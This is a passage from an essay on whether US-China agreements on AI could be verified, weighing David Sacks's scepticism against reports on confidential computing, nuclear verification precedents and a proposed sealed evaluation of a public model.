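David Sacks, one of President Trump's main advisers on AI, thinks the whole effort is misguided. He told Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike Soviet promises during the Cold War, a Chinese promise about AI would be impossible to check. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press article *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

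Sacks is right about the most important things a government would want to know today, because no outsider can reliably tell what a Chinese or American company is training inside its data centres. He is wrong if he means that nothing about AI can be checked, since anyone can confirm that a published Chinese model is the one CAISI tested. He also makes Cold War verification sound easier than it was, because detecting secret Soviet nuclear tests looked very hard until seismology improved.

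The optimists' own writings contain plenty of support for scepticism. The Oxford report found no existing system that meets its standard, and its practical example of confidential computing in AI evaluation is a small one that the privacy group OpenMined described in December 2024. Its estimate of a few years may also be too short. The Trilateral Initiative's plutonium device was designed for a far simpler check, yet took thirteen years to reach a prototype. AI companies would also have to open their data centres to the installers while competing to build the next model.

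*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful. It concludes that the difficulties of checking large-scale AI development could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors managed, provided governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete inspection system with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. This answers part of Sacks's objection, because a government that doesn't develop the tools until it wants an agreement won't yet be able to verify one.

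American and Chinese engineers could start by running a sealed evaluation on a model whose weights are already public. If the evaluation system leaked, neither country would lose a secret, and anyone could compare the sealed result with an ordinary test of the same model. The Joint Verification Experiment is a partial precedent for this trial. The engineers should probably then spend some months trying to break into their own system, because nobody knows how well it would withstand an attack by a determined state.
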